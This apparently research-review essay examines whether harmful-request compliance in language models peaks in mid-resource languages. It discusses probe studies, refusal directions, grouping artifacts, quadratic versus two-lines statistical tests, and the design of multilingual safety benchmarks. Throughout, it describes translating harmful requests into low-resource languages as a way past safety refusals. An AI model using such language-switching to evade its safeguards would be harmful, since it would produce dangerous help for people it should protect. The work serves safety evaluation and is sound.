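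The drops measure that weakness imperfectly because the harmful requests also changed, from AdvBench in the easy test to XSTest in the hard one. The paper also describes XSTest's harmful requests as safe, presumably by mistake, since XSTest contains 200 unsafe requests and 250 safe ones, the same numbers the paper used. The results within the hard test are more informative because every language had translations of the same requests. In that test, recognition held up in mid-resource languages and fell sharply in low-resource ones.

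Poor translation in general is unlikely to explain that fall. Balani and Panda translated the requests with a small model, then translated them back and measured how closely they matched the original English. The match was nearly the same for Telugu, Arabic and Vietnamese, but the fall was 0.21 in Telugu, 0.04 in Arabic and 0.02 in Vietnamese. This doesn't rule out errors in the words that matter most. If a translation turns "kill the lights" into a phrase about killing, a harmless request becomes alarming even though most of its text still matches.

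How a model splits words may also matter. Qwen's tokenizer used about eight tokens per English word in Telugu and five in Amharic, compared with about one in Mandarin. After Balani and Panda allowed for this and for translation quality, the resource group no longer had a statistically significant effect, but nine languages are too few to show that the group is irrelevant. Hindi also needed about five tokens per word and lost little, so word-splitting can't be the whole explanation.

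The probes may also miss information about harm because of their position. Balani and Panda, like Aziz and colleagues, read the activations at the end of the formatting, where Zhao and colleagues found mostly information about refusal. A high AUC there is good evidence that information about harm has reached that point, but a low AUC is weaker evidence that the model never detected the harm, because the signal might still be present at the last word of the request.

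A probe trained on English can also miss information that a model stores differently in another language. This may partly explain why Balani and Panda's probe reached only 0.79 in Swahili, while Ifebi and colleagues' Swahili probes reached at least 0.85 on paired requests.

### Which parts of the prediction hold

There is good evidence that models still recognise harmful requests in mid-resource languages. AUC was high in those languages in all three studies that measured it, including on XSTest's deceptive requests. But the models also refused most harmful requests in those languages. Aziz and colleagues found a much wider gap between recognition and refusal in low-resource languages. Models do recognise harmful requests and still answer them, as the crossover predicts for the middle of the range, but this seems to happen mainly in languages that most researchers call low-resource. That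 fits a peak in usable harmful answers within the low-resource group better than one in the mid-resource group.

It is less certain that models barely recognise harm in the languages with the least text. Amharic has the worst result in the hard test, and Yoruba and Zulu have the worst in Minionese, but Aziz and colleagues found recognition well above chance in Amharic and Yoruba. Their harmless requests were easier to tell from harmful ones, which probably explains much of the difference. The hard test is the better guide for a developer who wants to know whether a model can distinguish a dangerous request from an innocent one that sounds similar.

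*The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* gives a bleaker picture, using a different measure. The researchers took the difference between harmful and harmless requests in each of four African languages and calculated how much of the English refusal direction it contained:

share retained = (English direction · difference in the other language) / (English direction · English direction),

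where the dot multiplies two lists of numbers entry by entry and adds up the results. For most pairs of model and language, the share was below 10%. The main exception was Swahili in Llama, at 27%.

The AUC can be high even when the share is small. If the gap between harmful and harmless scores and the spread of the scores both shrink to a tenth of their English size, the AUC doesn't change. But the share in Llama was −7% for Amharic, so harmful requests scored lower on average than harmless ones. That is hard to reconcile with Aziz and colleagues' results. They used different requests, a direction from ten languages instead of one, and an earlier layer of Llama, any of which could contribute to the difference.

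A probe may work even when the model doesn't understand the request. A few alarming words could be enough to separate harmful requests from everyday ones, but the model can't give a usable answer without understanding what the person wants. The small models in *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* often lacked that understanding in lower-resource languages. Of their answers that weren't harmful, 70% were refusals in English, compared with 23% to 61% in the other six languages, where more of the answers were failures. This supports the part of the crossover in which poor ability limits harm, whether or not the model recognises the request as harmful.

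Which repair a developer should try depends on whether a language is more like A or B. If the signal separates harmful requests from innocent ones well but falls below the threshold for refusal, a few dozen examples may be enough to reset the threshold. If Amharic is closer to B, a lower threshold would also make the model refuse many innocent requests that sound dangerous, so the developer would first have to improve the model's Amharic. *The Language Barrier* found that safety training achieved little in low-resource languages, which is consistent with this.

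## Whether the published comparisons can show a peak

Nearly all comparisons so far put a few languages into three or four groups and compare the groups' averages. The averages can show a peak only if the researchers set sensible boundaries between the groups and choose languages typical of each group.

### The same language in different groups

The next table shows where five studies put seven languages. A dash means that the study's main test left the language out.

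| Language | Yong and colleagues | Deng and colleagues | Tang and colleagues | Ifebi and colleagues | Aziz and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese | – | – | – | second of four | high |
| Arabic | high | mid | – | second of four | mid |
| Korean | – | mid | mid | second of four | mid |
| Thai | mid | mid | mid | – | mid |
| Hindi | high | – | high | third of four | mid |
| Bengali | mid | low | low | – | – |
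| Swahili | – | low | – | third of four | low |

Some of the disagreement comes from how the papers define resource level. Tang and colleagues used the number of speakers, which makes Hindi high-resource, while Aziz and colleagues used share of Common Crawl, which makes it mid-resource. Ifebi and colleagues put Hindi and Swahili in the same group, although Hindi's share of the crawl is about 20 times Swahili's. They acknowledge that a language's resource group is an imperfect guide to safety risk.

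Moving a single language between resource groups can create or remove a peak. Suppose a researcher measures usable harm in eight languages. The (invented) rates are 4%, 5% and 6% in three high-resource languages, 10% and 14% in two mid-resource ones, and 12% and 15% in two low-resource ones. The eighth language, X, has a rate of 30% and lies near the boundary between the mid- and low-resource groups.

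| | High-resource average | Mid-resource average | Low-resource average |
|---|---|---|---|
| X counted as mid-resource | 5% | 18% | 13.5% |
| X counted as low-resource | 5% | 12% | 19% |

The first row has a peak in the middle and the second has a steady rise, but both come from the same answers.

Deng and colleagues' results for ChatGPT also depend on how the languages are grouped. They counted Bengali as low-resource, and the average unsafe rate rose from 4% in high-resource languages to 11% in mid-resource and 15% in low-resource ones. If they had counted Bengali as mid-resource, as Yong and colleagues did, the averages would have been 4%, 16% and 8%, which looks like good evidence for a peak in mid-resource languages. GPT-4's averages would still have risen, from 4% to 6% to 9%, so that result depends less on the grouping.

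### Two or three languages per group

Languages in the same group also differ in ways that have little to do with the amount of text, such as their script, their similarity to English and whether the developer gave them extra safety training. In a group of three, one unusual language can shift the average a lot.

In Deng and colleagues' results, ChatGPT's unsafe rates had a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points among the high-resource languages (excluding English), 6 among the mid-resource ones and 12 among the low-resource ones. If we treat the languages as random samples from their groups, the difference between the mid- and low-resource averages is 3.6 points, with a standard error of 7.6. That is compatible with a large rise, no change or a sizeable fall. Sending more requests would barely reduce the uncertainty, because most of it comes from having only three languages in each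 group. Zhang and colleagues collected 1.9 million answers, but in only ten languages.

*Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?* contains the closest published statement of a peak in mid-resource languages, but it covers only two languages in each group. With so few, the choice of languages can reverse the result, as a larger set from Aziz and colleagues shows. Llama 3.1 8B refused harmful requests more often in their ten high-resource languages (83.5%) than in their seven mid-resource ones (69.8%). If they had tested only Chinese and Japanese from the first group and Arabic and Hebrew from the second, the high-resource rate would have been 70% and the mid-resource rate 78%.

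Adding languages doesn't isolate the effect of resource level if the groups also differ in other ways. Seven of the ten high-resource languages in that study use the Latin alphabet, compared with none of the seven mid-resource languages and two of the six low-resource ones. Eight of the high-resource languages are Indo-European, compared with three of the mid-resource languages and one of the low-resource ones. Some of the gap between the groups could therefore come from script or language family.

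One solution is to compare languages that share a script. *TukaBench* (2026), a test of harmful requests in African languages, found the clearest effect of resource level among languages written in the Latin alphabet. In those with more text, attacks succeeded less often and models gave fewer off-target answers.

### Fitting a curve

A researcher can place each language on a scale instead of sorting languages into groups. Kanepajs, Ivanov and Moulange (2024), in *Towards Safe Multilingual Frontier AI*, did this for the 24 official languages of the European Union. They translated 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests with Google Translate and sent them to five models. They then estimated how a model's chance of accepting a harmful request changed with the logarithm of the language's share of Common Crawl.

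GPT-4o and Mistral Large 2 accepted harmful requests more often in languages with less text. If the analysis used natural logarithms, each tenfold drop in a language's share of text raised the odds of acceptance by about 41% for GPT-4o and 55% for Mistral. The other three models (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 405B) showed no clear relationship. The main analysis probably overstates the statistical significance, because it treated each model's 2,400 answers to harmful requests as independent observations although they came from only 24 languages.

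The formula also has only one slope, so the fitted curve can rise or fall but not both. In the first worked example of the crossover, usable harm climbs from 2% to 78% as text gets scarcer and then drops to 12%. A straight line fitted to those six points rises from 20% to 47% and shows no peak.

The usual remedy is to add a squared term:

harm = b₀ + b₁x + b₂x²,

where x is the logarithm of the language's share. If b₂ is negative and statistically significant, the researcher concludes that harm rises and then falls. But b₂ can also be negative when harm rises and then levels off. The next table has six invented languages in which harm never falls.

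| Share of web text | Actual harm (%) | Harm according to the fitted curve (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2 | 6 |
| 1% | 30 | 24 |
| 0.1% | 38 | 37 |
| 0.01% | 40 | 43 |
| 0.001% | 41 | 44 |
| 0.0001% | 41 | 38 |

The squared term is significant (p ≈ 0.035), and the fitted curve drops by about six points at the end. But a quadratic curve can't rise steeply and then stay flat. It bends to follow the steep rise between the first two languages and keeps bending until it turns downwards.

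*Two-lines* (Simonsohn, 2017) reported that a regression with a squared term can find a U-shape, or an upside-down one, in up to 100% of simulated datasets that have none. *Bending Over Backwards* (Simonsohn, 2025) reanalysed a real survey that seemed to show that people are most creative when they use AI moderately. The squared term was significant, but few participants used AI heavily, and the apparent decline among them came from a steep rise among those who used it least. When Simonsohn left out the lightest users, the decline disappeared.

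### The two-lines test

Simonsohn proposed a stricter test, which he later published in full as *Two Lines* (2018). To apply it to languages, a researcher would pick a breakpoint on the scale and fit one straight line to the languages with more text and another to those with less. As text gets scarcer, harm would have to rise along the first line and fall along the second, with each slope statistically significant on its own.

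The relationship doesn't have to be straight, because each line only estimates the average slope on its side of the breakpoint. The lines don't have to meet either, and forcing them to meet can produce false peaks. An algorithm that Simonsohn named "Robin Hood" sets the breakpoint to strengthen the weaker line at the expense of the stronger one. The six invented languages fail the test because harm doesn't fall after any breakpoint. The survey on AI and creativity also failed it (p = 0.81).

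The original version could produce too many false positives when the data were noisier on one side of the breakpoint. A reader found an example where the false-positive rate was about 20%, and Simonsohn fixed the problem by using standard errors that allow the noise to vary. Studies of languages would need this correction because ChatGPT's unsafe rates varied about four times as much among low-resource languages as among high-resource ones.

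The test also needs many more languages than most studies have. Suppose usable harm rises by 20 percentage points up to the peak and falls by 20 after it, and individual languages vary around this curve with a standard deviation of 10 points. If the languages are evenly spaced and the researcher knows where the peak is, a study needs about 30 languages on each side for an 80% chance that both slopes are significant. If the rise and fall are only 10 points each, it needs about four times as many.

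### A study that would be enough

A convincing study would need about 60 languages, spread evenly from English down to languages that the model can barely write. Researchers should choose them so that script and language family don't change systematically with the amount of training text. They should also test some models with published training data, such as Olmo and Apertus, so that they can measure the amount of text in each language instead of guessing it from a web crawl.

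About 100 harmful requests per language would be enough to test for a peak. With 100 requests, a rate of 20% has a standard error of 4 percentage points, which is small compared with the differences between individual languages. Generating the answers would cost little, since Kanepajs and colleagues spent about $135 on 24,000 of them.

The translations are harder to get right. Kanepajs and colleagues checked the 19 harmful requests that had been accepted in Latvian and found that two had become harmless in translation. Native speakers should check every request and ideally write some themselves. Translated requests are a fair test of what an outside attacker would get, but ordinary speakers ask about local people, places and problems. *TukaBench* found that requests with African names, institutions and situations exposed more safety failures than directly translated ones.

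Native speakers should also label each answer as a refusal, a useless answer or a usable one, and grade the usable ones for quality. If reading an answer takes two minutes, 100 answers from each of three models would take ten hours per language.

Researchers should also give the models a harmless version of every harmful request, for example a request for a letter of complaint instead of a threatening one. If a model can't write the complaint in Igala, it probably can't write the threat either. The quality of the harmless answers measures competence, and safety training affects it much less than it affects the harmful answers. Without this measure, a researcher can't tell whether harm decreases in the rarest languages because the model is incapable or for some other reason, which seems to have been the case with ChatGPT in Swahili.

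Finally, the researchers should repeat the test on several generations of the same model. If the crossover explains the peak, the peak should move to languages with less text as newer generations become capable in more languages. If the same language is the worst in every generation, the cause is more likely something particular to that language.

### How close the existing datasets come

No published dataset meets all these requirements, but several meet some of them.

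| Dataset | Languages | Most useful features | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuwinger and colleagues | 60 | eight open models, matched harmless requests | no grading of usefulness |
| Kanepajs and colleagues | 24 | continuous scale, separate label for unclear answers | one slope, only official EU languages |
| Aziz and colleagues | 23 | refusals of harmful and harmless requests in each language | no measure of usefulness |
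| Ifebi and colleagues | 18 | closely matched harmless requests | weak check on coherence |
| Zhang and colleagues | 10 | ten attempts per request, graded safety scores | too few languages |
| *TukaBench* | African languages and English | refusals separated from off-target answers | no languages between English and the African ones |

*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) had people review the judge model's assessments in ten languages and measured how often they disagreed with it, a check that most of these comparisons lack. But it covered only two models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, and ten languages are too few for the two-lines test.

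*TukaBench* is more useful for checking whether harm falls at the bottom of the range. Switching from English to an African language mainly increased off-target answers, and successful attacks rose for some models but not for others. This fits the idea that poor ability limits harm. But among the Latin-script African languages, attacks succeeded more often where text was scarcer, which is the opposite of what the crossover predicts at the bottom.

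MSafeTemp, the dataset from Neuwinger and colleagues, comes closest overall to being able to show a peak. Its main test set expands 200 harmful English requests into 60 languages. Safety experts who spoke 11 of the languages rated a sample of the requests 4.43 out of 5 for naturalness. They agreed with 91% of the labels on harmful requests but only 65% of those on harmless ones, often because a request meant to be harmless still sounded dangerous.

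Neuwinger and colleagues used the harmless requests to measure unnecessary refusals, not answer quality. They also counted unsafe answers without grading how useful they were. A clear peak in their attack success rates would therefore not establish a peak in usable harmful answers, and a steady rise would not rule one out.

Their results do include two versions of one small model, Apertus 8B. Its average failure rate on the translated requests fell from 10.1% to 1.9% between versions, while its refusals of harmless requests rose from 10.2% to 25.1%. The newer version may therefore be more reluctant to answer in general, as well as better at recognising harm. Comparing the two versions language by language could show whether the languages with the highest failure rates changed.

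Some of the other models failed too rarely to show whether there is a peak. Qwen3.5-27B, for example, failed on only 0.4% of the translated requests. Olmo-3.1-32B is a better candidate, since it failed on none of the original English requests but on an average of 13.7% of the translated ones. The 60 languages may be just enough for a two-lines test of Olmo's failure rates, but native speakers would have to grade its answers before anyone could run the same test on usable harm.
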